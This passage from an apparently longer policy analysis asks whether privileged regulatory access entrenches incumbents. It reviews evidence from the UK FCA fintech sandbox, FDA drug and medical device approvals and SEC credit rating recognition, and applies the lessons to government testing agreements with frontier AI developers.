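A company's position on exemptions can help show whether it supports regulation to raise its rivals' costs. A company with that aim would support strict rules and oppose any exemption that covers a close competitor, though it could accept exemptions for firms too small to threaten it. If Amodei's account of Anthropic's motives is right, the company would support relief for a rival with a near-frontier model and modest revenue, even when that rival is taking its customers. Records of a company's lobbying on where to set the exemption threshold would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its statements in favour of start-ups.

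Timing is the best test of the idea that firms volunteer to forestall a law. Firms should make more promises when legislation looks likely and drop them when it no longer does. Altman's record fits this loosely. He asked for licensing in 2023, and in May 2025 he told a friendlier Senate hearing that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reported. If OpenAI had wanted a licence mainly to keep competitors out, it would have had good reason to keep asking in 2025, when it had more of them. But Altman may have changed his mind, or adapted to a new administration and to worries about China. Two appearances by one executive are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

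The kind of capture Laffont and Tirole describe would show up in what the agency leaves out of its reports. An inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the test results could compare them with what officials reported. Omissions would support the theory if they favoured developers that had long relationships with the testers or later hired them. If omissions were just as common for other developers, secrecy would be the more likely cause.

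Comparing waiting times between developers that have early access and similar ones that don't would require each reviewed model's submission and clearance dates, its developer's size, and whether the developer had a standing agreement. If all developers above the threshold wait equally long while those below it catch up, early access is reducing the leaders' lead.

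## Fintech sandbox studies: what happened to firms inside and outside

Economists have made roughly this kind of comparison in British finance. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises UK financial firms, opened a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms try a product on real customers under its supervision and with some rules eased. Most of the firms that joined were fintechs, companies that use new technology to sell financial services. They entered in batches, and the FCA published their names, so researchers could follow them and compare them with similar firms outside.

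Researchers have measured outcomes fairly well for firms inside fintech sandboxes, but they know much less about the firms outside. The entrenchment claim depends on evidence about the outside firms, because a regulator can help one company without harming another.

### How the sandbox works

Sandboxes exist partly because ordinary rules can favour incumbents. Sarro explains in *Sandbox Fictions* (2025) that regulators write rules with existing business models in mind, and that these rules may accidentally block a promising new product. A sandbox gives the firm temporary, tailored rules while the regulator works out whether the permanent ones should change.

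The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions for entering the sandbox. A firm must provide or support financial services in the UK, its product must be genuinely innovative, and consumers must stand to benefit. The firm must also need the sandbox and be ready to start testing. Size and profitability are not among the conditions. The FCA accepted 118 of the 375 firms that applied in the first five rounds, and it does not publish the names of those it rejected.

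Each firm accepted into the sandbox gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains how the rules apply. Most start-ups need a restricted authorisation, a licence that lets them sell the product only to a limited number of customers. The FCA can also waive some of its rules, give individual guidance or promise not to take enforcement action. Tests last about six months. The firm then writes a final report and leaves the sandbox. If it wants to sell the product more widely, it applies for full authorisation.

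The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) gives the example of Laka, a start-up that insures bicycles. Its customers pay at the end of each month, based on that month's claims. The FCA first gave Laka an informal view of which regulated activities this involved, and Laka then applied for a restricted authorisation. They agreed on a testing plan, and Laka capped its premiums so that customers would know the most they could owe. Laka is now authorised without restrictions.

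Firms in the sandbox also get licensed faster. The FCA took about 60% of the usual time to decide applications from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the scheme. That figure excludes the weeks of help before they applied, and the samples were small. On the other hand, many of these firms had unusual business models that would normally take longer to assess.

The sandbox doesn't remove every obstacle. Nine of the first 50 firms never ran their tests, some because they couldn't reach agreements with the partners they needed. Several banks refused to open accounts for sandbox firms, and the FCA was concerned by what looked like blanket refusals. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves often couldn't meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test.

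### Funding, survival and patents

The most detailed study of the firms inside is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), first released as a working paper in 2020. Of the 118 firms in the first five batches, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019, the researchers found 106 in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. They excluded eight that were large or listed companies or belonged to one, such as Lloyds and HSBC, along with firms that had missing information. They followed the remaining 56 firms quarter by quarter from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019.

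Comparing these firms with ordinary fintechs could mislead, because the FCA had chosen them. A staggered design instead compares them with firms that the FCA also chose but that entered the sandbox later. In early 2017, for example, the first cohort was already in the sandbox, while the fourth would not enter until July 2018. The fourth cohort can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened to the first without the sandbox.

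In a hypothetical example, firms in the first cohort raised an average of $1 million a year before entering the sandbox and $1.6 million a year afterwards. Over the same period, the average for firms that had yet to enter rose from $1 million to $1.4 million. Subtracting that $400,000 rise from the first cohort's $600,000 rise gives an estimated sandbox effect of $200,000 a year. The estimate is right only if average funding would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the sandbox.

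To check this assumption, Cornelli and colleagues compared the cohorts and found that their firms were broadly alike in age, revenue and number of chief executives, although the fifth had fewer firms from London and the third had more firms with a male chief executive. They also found no sign that funding rose faster in the year before a firm entered.

In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital (roughly $700,000) than firms that had yet to enter. The chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about 50% relative to the 6.1% average. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and faded after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues also compared the sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered, matched by age, location, industry, business stage and the chief executive's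 gender, and found almost the same result, 15.1%.

The estimated effect on a firm's chance of raising money is more reliable than the 15% estimate for the amount raised. The data record each firm's fundraising by quarter, and about 94% of these amounts are zero. Zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the size of the estimated effect depend on the unit of money. If a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the measure rises by about 13.8 when amounts are in dollars but only 0.7 when they are in millions. Other statistical models gave similar results, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but 15% is a rough estimate of its size.

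Another weakness of staggered designs is that they also compare later cohorts with earlier ones already in the sandbox. If the early firms' funding boost is fading by then, the later entrants look better than they should. The comparison with firms that never entered suffers less from this problem, so it is reassuring that the two results agree.

Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive. By early 2022, about 75% were still operating, against about 60% of the matched firms outside. After adjustments for industry, age and location, the gap was between 14 and 18 percentage points. But this result doesn't benefit from the staggered design, because it compares firms that got in with firms that didn't. A firm also had to be operating to enter the sandbox, while the matching, as Cornelli and colleagues describe it, didn't require outside firms to have survived that long. This difference would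 exaggerate the sandbox firms' survival advantage.

The chance that a sandbox firm received a patent in a given quarter rose by 1.6 percentage points after entry, from a low base. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that easier access to capital encouraged innovation. The timing makes this doubtful, because patent offices often take years to grant a patent, and even the first cohort had been in the sandbox for less than three years when the data ended. Some of these patents probably came from work the firms did before entering.

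### Why investors responded

Investors know little about a young company with a new product, and may not know whether the product is legal. The sandbox could reassure them because the regulator is watching the firm. It could also save the firm money, since the case officer gives advice that the firm would otherwise buy from lawyers. If either explanation is right, the firms that gain most should be those investors know least about or those with the least legal expertise.

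Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose more where investors were likely to know less about the firm. The estimated rise in capital was about 11% for firms less than four years old and about 3% for older ones. Venture capital deals, which back young companies with little track record, increased about twice as much as other deals. Foreign investors increased their funding by 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for British investors. Investors new to the firm increased theirs by 4.1%, compared with 2.5% for existing investors.

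The evidence on legal costs is less direct. Firms whose chief executive had a legal background gained about half as much as other firms, presumably because they needed the case officer less.

Cornelli and colleagues accept that entry could also work as a "stamp of approval", whatever the investor learns about the firm. This matters for entrenchment because money goes to a better company if supervision shows investors that a firm is well run, but may go to a worse one if they are reacting only to the FCA's name, in which case its rivals lose for reasons unrelated to quality. The data can't fully separate the two explanations, because inexperienced or distant investors would also be more likely to rely on the FCA's name.

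Cornelli and colleagues had initially excluded the large firms, which are the ones most like frontier developers. When they added these firms back, they found no gain in the firms' funding. If anything, the large firms raised less after entering the sandbox, mainly because two of them had raised a great deal beforehand. Eight companies are too few to prove anything, but the result fits the explanation that sandboxes help firms raise money by giving investors information about them, since investors can already learn about a company like HSBC without a sandbox.

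### How much of the gain is selection

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They separated screening, the effect of being chosen, from momentum, any improvement after entry. They paired each sandbox company with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, excluding companies more than seven years old at entry. This gave 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 with fundraising data.

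The sandbox companies were stronger than the companies they were paired with. They had 22 employees on average, against 11, and raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, against 12.8%. But they were already strong before they entered. They raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before the sandbox and 16.2% afterwards, and Hellmann and colleagues found no significant change after standard statistical adjustments. The researchers concluded that the sandbox's screening, which selected stronger companies, mattered more than any momentum companies gained from taking part.

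The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Hellmann and colleagues compared only sandbox companies with one another, as Cornelli and colleagues did, they estimated that entry raised the chance of getting capital by 1.4 percentage points a quarter. Their reported uncertainty implies a range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9. Cornelli and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 points is well within that range, so Hellmann and colleagues' data can't rule out a gain of that size. They attribute some of the difference to how each team adjusted for company characteristics.

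The FCA could compare sandbox firms with the applicants it had rejected, which outside researchers could not do. Of the 24 companies that tested in the first cohort, 76% were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of rejected applicants. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than fintechs in general because they also wanted to enter the sandbox. But the FCA turns away firms that aren't ready to test, and those firms are probably more likely to fail anyway. With 24 companies, the gap also amounts to fewer than five survivors. The FCA concedes that it is "very difficult" to establish a causal link.

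A staggered design removes lasting differences between firms but not differences in timing. A firm enters the sandbox when it has a product ready for customers, which is also when it needs money for a launch, so its funding might rise after entry even if the FCA did nothing. Some firms may also delay raising money until they hear whether they were accepted. Cornelli and colleagues recognise both problems. The lack of a rise in funding before entry doesn't rule them out, because a firm can become ready suddenly.

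Their best answer is to compare different investors in the same firm in the same quarter. A better product or a new manager should make the firm more attractive to all its investors, yet foreign and first-time investors still responded more strongly. This makes it harder to argue that improvements in the firms explain everything. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a firm preparing a launch may also look for new investors.

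Selection could account for the whole survival gap. It could also account for a good part of the increase in funding, though probably not all of it, given how the increase varied between investors. Firms may also have raised some of the extra funding a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have. That would explain why the effect faded, and it would mean the sandbox gave firms a head start rather than a lasting advantage.

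### The firms left outside

None of this shows whether firms outside the sandbox lost anything. Cornelli and colleagues assumed that money raised by one firm does not affect what another can raise. They thought this reasonable because the firms were small and British venture capital investment totaled about £3.8 billion in 2016. But their method can't detect harm to rivals. If a sandbox firm gains $10 million and a rival outside loses $5 million as a result, the gap between them grows by $15 million, and they would count all of it as a benefit of the sandbox.

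Hellmann and colleagues looked directly for spillovers, which are effects of the sandbox on firms outside it. They counted new high-growth companies outside the sandbox in 23 industries between 2015 and 2020. When one more company from an industry entered the sandbox, about 9% more start-ups appeared in that industry two quarters later and about 6% more in the quarter after that. The number of outside companies raising capital in a quarter was also about 4% higher a year after the entry. There was no similar rise before the entry, which counts against the idea that firms were joining from industries already growing.

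Some fintech sandbox research suggests that firms outside can copy solutions that a regulator has already accepted. For instance, the first regulated British platform for investing in start-ups online agreed with the FCA that customers could certify themselves as suitable investors by completing short tutorials and quizzes. A competitor starting later would know that the FCA was likely to accept the same method, without paying to settle the question as the first company had.

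This is the best available evidence against the claim that privileged access shuts others out, but it is not strong. Hellmann and colleagues made eight estimates for the four quarters after entry, four for new companies and four for fundraising. Only three were statistically significant, one of them only by a lenient standard. The industry categories are also very broad. Of the 46 sandbox companies in the main sample, 20 belonged to either "computer programming" or "other information technology and computer service activities". A payments app and a maker of hospital software could fall into the same category without competing, so a sandbox firm's closest rival could have suffered while the industry grew.

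Studies that compare countries are less useful still. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025), a sceptical review of ten years of evidence, cites a 2020 study by Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo, which reported that sandboxes helped fintechs attract venture capital. But a country's total funding combines firms inside and outside its sandbox, so it can't show whether one group gained at the other's expense. Governments also tend to open sandboxes when they are already trying to attract fintechs. Britain's share of worldwide fintech funding rose from less than 15% in 2010–14 to more than 20% in 2015–19, but the FCA had also started an advice service for innovative firms in 2014, and much else changed in those years.

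In 2017 the FCA thought it was too early for firm conclusions about its effect on competition. In 2019 it pointed to established companies that had launched products similar to those of start-ups it had supported, but said it could not show that the start-ups had prompted those launches. It had no estimate of any effect on prices.

The FCA found that incumbents were more involved than one might expect in a scheme meant to encourage competition with them. About half of all tests involved a partnership between a start-up and an established company. HSBC, for example, tested a savings app with a start-up called Pariti. Large companies also applied in their own right, five in the first round and nine in the fifth. Partnerships gave start-ups access to customers they couldn't have reached alone, and gave banks new technology without the cost of developing it. A sandbox can therefore help both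 newcomers and incumbents, and if anyone loses, it may be start-ups without a partner.

### The case that sandboxes create privilege

In *The Sandbox Paradox*, the legal scholars Knight and Mitchell describe how a sandbox might harm the firms outside it. A sandbox has to offer participants something valuable, or no one would apply. But anything that makes business cheaper or easier for one firm puts its competitors at a disadvantage. Knight and Mitchell call this advantage a regulatory privilege.

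In their example, Firm A gets a limited licence through the sandbox while Firm B must apply for a full one. Firm A can win customers and build its brand while Firm B is still spending money on its application. Firm A may also find it easier to attract investors, and it gets free answers from the regulator. Firm B can ask a law firm the same questions, but it must pay for the answers and can be less sure of them. In some sandboxes, two firms could face different legal risks for the same conduct because only one has protection from enforcement.

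Drawing on Stigler, Knight and Mitchell also expect the firms already inside to want the scheme kept small.

Innovation requirements can make the problem worse. The FCA prefers products that are new or very different from what is on sale to those with many close competitors. If officials apply this strictly, they might reject a start-up because a rival with a similar idea got there first. This is odd for a scheme meant to promote competition, since consumers often benefit most when the second and third firms enter the market.

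Knight and Mitchell acknowledge that they had little data and were pointing out a risk. They don't claim that the harm outweighs the benefits. Their argument is logically sound, but how much Firm B loses depends on how long it has to wait and whether it can copy what Firm A did. The effect on funding fades, which suggests the advantage may often be temporary, and the spillovers suggest copying sometimes works.

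Some sandboxes had rules that reduced the privilege, as Knight and Mitchell describe:

- Australia's original sandbox let any firm that met set criteria start testing after notifying the regulator, without waiting to be chosen. Since September 2020 firms have also had to pass tests of innovation and public benefit, and officials have had 30 days to object.
- Utah counted it in an applicant's favour if a competitor was already in the sandbox, and it had to give rejected firms written reasons.
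- The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let a firm with a very similar product apply for the same treatment as a rival, using public information about the rival's product.
- Arizona and Utah had 90 days to decide on an application, and the Bureau normally had 60.

Equal treatment for rivals probably does the most to prevent lasting privilege. The first firm still gets a few months' lead as a reward for going first, but it can't keep the better terms to itself. Australia's system goes further by giving officials much less discretion, though they then learn less about each firm.

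In more recent work, Allen reports Sarro's finding that Canadian regulators kept using sandbox arrangements to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Sarro also found that officials tended to act on risks that resembled familiar ones, or after serious harm to customers had drawn public attention. If special terms can continue for years, the claim that a sandbox gives only a temporary advantage is weaker.

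Allen also worries that close contact could bias the regulator. Officials who have chosen a firm may come to want it to succeed, and if most of their information comes from the industry, they may adopt its views, which some scholars call cognitive capture. She adds that because firms choose to apply, the regulator learns little about companies that designed their products to follow the existing rules, or about those that say the rules don't apply to them. Her argument about capture is mostly theoretical, but she is right that the statistical studies measure benefits to innovators and leave out consumers.

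### From fintech to frontier AI

AI testing agreements differ from the FCA's sandbox on nearly every point that the studies examine:

| | FCA sandbox | US testing of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly start-ups, 118 of them accepted in five rounds | Five of the largest developers in May 2026 |
| How companies join | Open rounds with published conditions | Separate agreements, with the wider review framework unpublished |
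| Rules eased | Temporary limited licences and some waivers | None, since no licence is needed |
| What companies receive | A case officer and a route to a full licence | Information about their models' weaknesses and a contact in government |
| Duration | About six months | Standing agreements |
| What others can learn | Names of participants and some general guidance | Little about the classified benchmarks |

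Leading AI developers would not see the same increase in funding. The increase came mainly from investors who knew little about the firm, and large companies showed no gain. Investors don't need a government testing agreement to know that Google can build a model. An extra $700,000 would also make no difference to a frontier developer.

If a regulator's attention is worth most to young and little-known firms, as the same finding suggests, then testing agreements would be worth more to a new developer than to the five companies that had them in May. The companies that most need a government test to reassure their customers may therefore be the ones that don't get it. However, this applies a finding about investors to customers, and Cornelli and colleagues had no systematic data on sales.

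The benefit of faster licensing doesn't apply to AI developers either, at least in the United States, where they need no licence. A British firm can't offer a regulated financial product without authorisation, so a quicker decision lets it take on customers sooner. The comparison would be much closer if Congress made approval compulsory, because a developer with a long-standing relationship with the regulator could have a head start like Firm A's in Knight and Mitchell's example.

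The findings about help with the rules apply partly to AI. Frontier developers have lawyers and policy staff, so like the fintechs whose chief executives knew the law, they should gain less from official advice than a small company would. But private access to officials may be harder to replace in AI than in finance. A fintech outside the sandbox can hire a lawyer who knows the FCA's published rules, but a law firm can't tell an AI developer what is in a classified benchmark.

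The spillovers depend on openness, because fintechs outside the sandbox could copy a solution only if they could find out what the FCA had accepted. The FCA turned some of its informal advice into general guidance. Small AI developers also need to know about a safety measure before they can copy it. Publishing the review framework and general lessons from testing would bring AI testing closer to the conditions in which Hellmann and colleagues found more entry.

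The warning about selection applies even more strongly to AI, because governments have chosen to test the leading developers, whereas the FCA chose among hundreds of mostly small firms.

OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements about 20 months before Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did, which in principle allows a staggered comparison. But five companies and two dates are too few for a statistical test, and the later signatories had their own contacts with governments in the meantime. The five companies also compete for many of the same customers, so a gain for OpenAI could easily be a loss for Google. It was tolerable to assume that one small fintech's success didn't affect another's, but that assumption would be plainly wrong here.

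Capacity is a problem in both fields. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would take. The report also concluded that regulators could answer most questions raised in sandboxes without a live test, often through a cheaper advice office. For AI, a staffed help desk open to any developer might give smaller companies much of the benefit of access, even if the government could examine only a few models in depth. It would not replace those examinations, because answering questions about the rules doesn't reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

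Actual AI sandboxes are closer to the fintech schemes. The EU's AI Act requires them, and some American proposals would create them. The campaign group NTU has already called for limits on waivers to reduce the risk of regulatory privilege.

Some fintech start-ups had the FCA's support but couldn't run their planned tests because banks refused to give them the accounts they needed. This may be the most useful warning for anyone who hopes to help new AI developers by opening up access. A new AI developer needs computing power, which it often has to rent from companies that build competing models. Equal access to the government's testers would remove one disadvantage, but many new developers would still depend on competitors for computing power.

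## Approval and licensing regulators: how early entrants and newcomers fared

The fintech studies followed a few dozen small firms for a few years, but some American regulators have been choosing among companies for much longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided since 1938 which prescription drugs companies may sell, and its powers over medical devices date from 1976. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has recognised credit rating agencies since 1975.

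Early entrants fared better than newcomers in some cases and worse in others. The FDA approved the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones, but it took longer to approve the first medical device of its kind than the devices that imitated it. In credit ratings, the three agencies that the SEC recognised at the start still dominate, although since 2007 newcomers have been able to register on terms set by law.

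### How a neutral regulator can favour large companies

Large drug companies tend to win approval sooner. Mary Olson found this for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, and government auditors reported in 1995 that firms with more applications waited less. This pattern can arise even if the companies have not captured the agency, as a reader of Stigler would suspect they had. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) reproduces it in a mathematical model where no company has political influence and all of them make equally safe products.

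In the model, the regulator doesn't know how dangerous a new drug is. It starts from the average danger of all drugs, m, and the variance around that average, s. Trials then reveal harm gradually, with random noise. If x units of harm have occurred after t months, the regulator's estimate and its remaining uncertainty are:

estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

uncertainty = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

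Here σ² measures the noise in the trials. In an invented example, m is 10, s is 4, σ² is 16, and 24 units of harm occur in four months, or 6 a month. The estimate is then 8, halfway between the 10 the regulator expected and the 6 it saw, and its uncertainty has halved from 4 to 2.

The regulator also has to choose when to stop testing. Patients and politicians want the drug, so approving it brings a political benefit, A. But a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public, and Carpenter assumes that a recall can't repair the damage, because it shows everyone that the approval was a mistake. The regulator therefore has a reason to keep waiting even when a drug already looks safe enough. It approves only when

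estimated danger ≤ δA − value of waiting

where δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. If it had nothing left to learn, it would accept any danger up to δA. The value of waiting shrinks as uncertainty falls, so the standard becomes easier to meet as a review goes on.

Familiar companies gain from this. Carpenter assumes that part of a drug's danger comes from the company that makes it, for example through careless manufacturing, and the regulator learns about this danger from the company's earlier products. In the model, the regulator is a tenth as uncertain about a company with nine approved drugs and none pending as it is about a newcomer.

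Suppose that δA is 9 and that a newcomer's drug and a familiar company's drug both have an estimated danger of 8. If waiting is worth 2 in the newcomer's case, the regulator won't approve its drug until the estimate falls to 7 (9 − 2). If waiting is worth only 0.5 in the familiar company's case, the limit is 8.5, so its drug is approved immediately. Even if a poor safety record raised the familiar company's estimate to 8.3, its drug would still be approved first. Carpenter proves that such cases exist, though only when the record isn't too bad and the approval comes fairly early. If the review is long enough, trial data on the drug itself matter more than anything the regulator knew about the company.

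No one in this account has acted improperly. The regulator applies the same rule to every company, but a company waits less when officials have seen more of its products, and large companies submit more products.

### Why the first drug for a disease moves faster

Patients are another source of advantage for early entrants in Carpenter's model. He assumes that patients press the FDA hardest when they have no treatment, and stop once they have one that works tolerably. His example is AIDS activists, who besieged the FDA's headquarters while the drug ddI was under review, but protested the price of an earlier drug, AZT, by chaining themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange.

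The political benefit of approving a drug therefore depends on how many patients earlier drugs have left untreated. If a disease has 100,000 patients and each drug cures 40% of those who try it, the first drug would cure 40,000. The second would cure 40% of the remaining 60,000, or 24,000, and the third would cure 14,400. The biggest drop comes between the first drug and the second, and so does the biggest increase in waiting time. Leaving aside future drugs, a second drug would have to cure about 67% of the remaining patients for its approval to be worth as much to the regulator as the first. A second drug that cured 60% would be better than the first but could still wait longer for approval.

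This protection weakens when the regulator expects better products soon, because the first drug then looks less valuable. Large companies benefit more from it than small ones if, as Carpenter thinks, they tend to enter new markets earlier.

His results suggest ways to distinguish a learning regulator from a captured one. If familiarity explains large companies' advantage, most of that advantage should disappear when researchers compare companies with the same number of past applications. A company's safety record should also matter. The head start for early drugs should be larger where patients are well organised, whether or not the manufacturers are.

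The model takes the flow of applications as given and assumes that the agency never forgets what it learns, though Carpenter recognises that neither is realistic. Departing officials take their knowledge of companies with them, and he guesses that this would hurt large companies less because their reputations are public anyway. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a company that runs its own experiments before deciding whether to submit a product. When those experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and reject good ones from small companies. The pattern reverses when the experiments are long.

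### What the drug records show

Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the prediction about early drugs on 1,080 new compounds submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. They used duration analysis, which estimates how a drug's characteristics change the time until its approval. The characteristic of interest was order of entry, meaning whether the drug was the first for its disease, the second and so on. They used the logarithm of this number, so moving from first to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth.

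Drugs that entered later waited longer, over the whole period and in many parts of the sample. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with 3.6 more months of expected waiting. Disease characteristics strongly influenced this effect and company characteristics did not, which fits a regulator responding to patients better than one serving manufacturers. The effect seems to have grown after 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. It did not change after 1992, when companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews. If money bought favour for early entrants, the fees might have strengthened the effect, but this is weak evidence because every applicant had to pay them.

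The sample leaves out drugs that the FDA never approved, so it can't show whether the FDA also refused later entrants more often. Early drugs may also be easier to judge, since even a modest benefit is worth having when no other treatment exists. Many people would want the FDA to hurry in that case. The delay still puts the second drug's maker at a disadvantage, but it results from a sensible priority.

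The FDA also has a scheme that looks much more like early access. Its Breakthrough Therapy Designation, launched in 2012, gives selected drugs guidance from senior officials throughout their development. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a briefing by the think tank ITIF on a study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, reports that the scheme can shorten the time to market while maintaining safety standards, which suggests that contact with officials saves time. But the FDA gives the designation to a drug for a serious condition, on early evidence that it will be substantially better than existing treatments. Eligibility depends on the drug rather than the size of the company, so a start-up with one very promising drug can qualify. That is a fairer way to allocate officials' time than a standing agreement with a company, which covers whatever the company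 makes next.

### Medical devices: the first one waits longest

Medical device approvals suggest that the faster treatment early entrants received in drug approval does not extend to every field, so the leading AI developers may not get it just because they came first. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examines the FDA's approvals of high-risk devices, such as stents and replacement heart valves, between 1977 and 2007. It compares the first device in each category with the next one to enter it. The analysis covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

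The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the first followers, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the first follower. An early version of the study estimated the loss at roughly 8% of the revenue a company could expect over the product's lifetime. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reported Stern's estimate that the delay cost $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

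Stern found that a medical device's review time depended on whether it was clear what an application should contain, and had little to do with how novel the technology was. Once the requirements were clear, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%. A pioneer has to work out with the FDA which tests to run and how to judge the results, and later entrants can then read the answers in the agency's guidance. Competitors also benefit from the clinical data that the pioneer had to produce, as *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* points out for European manufacturers.

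This first-mover disadvantage is in the approval process, not necessarily in the market overall. When asked in a 2013 discussion on IGERT Video Hall whether being first was still worthwhile, Stern answered "absolutely", because the pioneer still has the market to itself for a time. Slow approval of pioneers shortens that period for devices, whereas slow approval of followers lengthens it for drugs. She did not attribute the contrast to a single cause, but FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports her observation that drugs are relatively uniform and have been regulated for decades. The FDA already knows roughly how to test a new pill, but may not know how to test the first device of its kind.

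The disadvantage of going first doesn't necessarily help small companies. Private firms with revenues under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first ones, according to Fierce Biotech. Small firms might avoid going first because they can't afford the wait, though they might also lack the money for the research. Either way, a system that delays the first company while developing guidance for everyone can leave pioneering to companies rich enough to afford the delay.

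### What happened when the FDA eased its rules

Stern compared products under the same rules, while Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the rules changed. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical trials, and their applications cost $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices must show that a new device is similar to one already on sale, which on average costs $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices need to do little more than register.

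Officials sometimes move a type of device to a lower class as they learn that it is safe. Rogers compared the types that moved with several groups of similar types that stayed in their class or moved later. The groups had followed similar trends before the changes, and manufacturers could not easily predict when a type would move, so the comparison is better than most in this field.

When the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II, the number of entrants that had never had a device approved rose tenfold, while the number that had approved devices of other types rose fourfold. Moving a type of device from Class II to Class I tripled the number of first-time entrants but did not change the number of established ones, and the prices of medical procedures using those devices fell by a quarter. Small firms and firms with little FDA experience increased their innovation most.

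Heavy approval requirements had evidently kept newcomers out. Rogers infers from the gains of inexperienced firms that knowledge of how to deal with the FDA stays inside the companies that acquire it. This resembles the familiarity Carpenter describes, except that here the company has learned about the regulator rather than the reverse. The followers Stern studied could use what the pioneer had taught the FDA, but an experienced follower could probably use it better than a new one.

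Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not rise significantly after the rules were eased, and reports of harm fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers thinks lawsuits are part of the reason, since makers of Class I devices lose the legal protection that FDA approval gave them. His results are a good argument for relaxing the tests once a technology is familiar. But he studied only established types of device with known risks, so they provide little evidence about whether to test new technologies.

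They measure the burden of oversight that applies to everyone, not privileged access. That burden can be very large without any favouritism.

### Credit ratings: recognition without published criteria

The history of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, comes closest to what critics fear in AI. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to enforce its net capital rule, which sets how much capital brokers must hold, and had to decide whose ratings would count. Its staff chose three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, because the market already used their ratings nationally. They became the first "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

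The SEC never defined the term or told other agencies how to qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), its approach was in effect "we know it when we see it". By 2000 it had added only four more agencies. A newcomer had to be widely used to gain recognition, but brokers had less reason to use an agency whose ratings didn't count under the SEC's rule.

Congress ended this circularity in 2006 with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act. An agency now applies on a standard form, and the SEC must register it if it meets the statutory requirements, unless the SEC finds that the agency lacks adequate money or management or that there would be grounds to suspend it. Registrations began in 2007. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, although no new agency applied that year, according to the SEC's staff report of January 2025.

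The combined market share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch has fallen very slowly. They accounted for 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007, 96% in 2012 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market*, 2012) and 94.15% at the end of 2023. They also earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023.

Those totals understate the competition, because government bonds make up more than three quarters of the count and the three leaders hold almost all of those ratings. Without government bonds, their share is about 79%. In insurance, the specialist A.M. Best has the most ratings outstanding. Two medium-sized agencies, DBRS and KBRA, have done well with securities backed by loans, especially some newer kinds, such as those based on consumer loans from online lending platforms. In 2023, KBRA rated 63% of American commercial mortgage securities by value, excluding government-backed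 ones, while Moody's rated 50% (several agencies can rate the same deal). Newcomers seem to have succeeded where investors had not yet settled on a familiar agency.

### Why the concentration outlasted the privilege

The SEC's recognition may never have mattered much. The three agencies were dominant before 1975, which is why the staff chose them. Investors like ratings that they can compare across thousands of bonds, which favours the agencies that have already rated the most. Scale also seems to raise revenue per analyst. The smaller agencies employ 19% of the analysts but earn about 8% of the revenue, so the leaders earn more than two and a half times as much per analyst.

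Another reading is that the privilege shaped investors' habits, and those habits outlasted it. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, mutual funds, pension plans and insurers often have their own rules requiring bonds to carry a rating from S&P or Moody's, and sometimes Fitch. The piece adds that a major bond index, owned by S&P, excludes smaller agencies' ratings. An act of Congress that opens the register to more agencies doesn't change thousands of private investment mandates.

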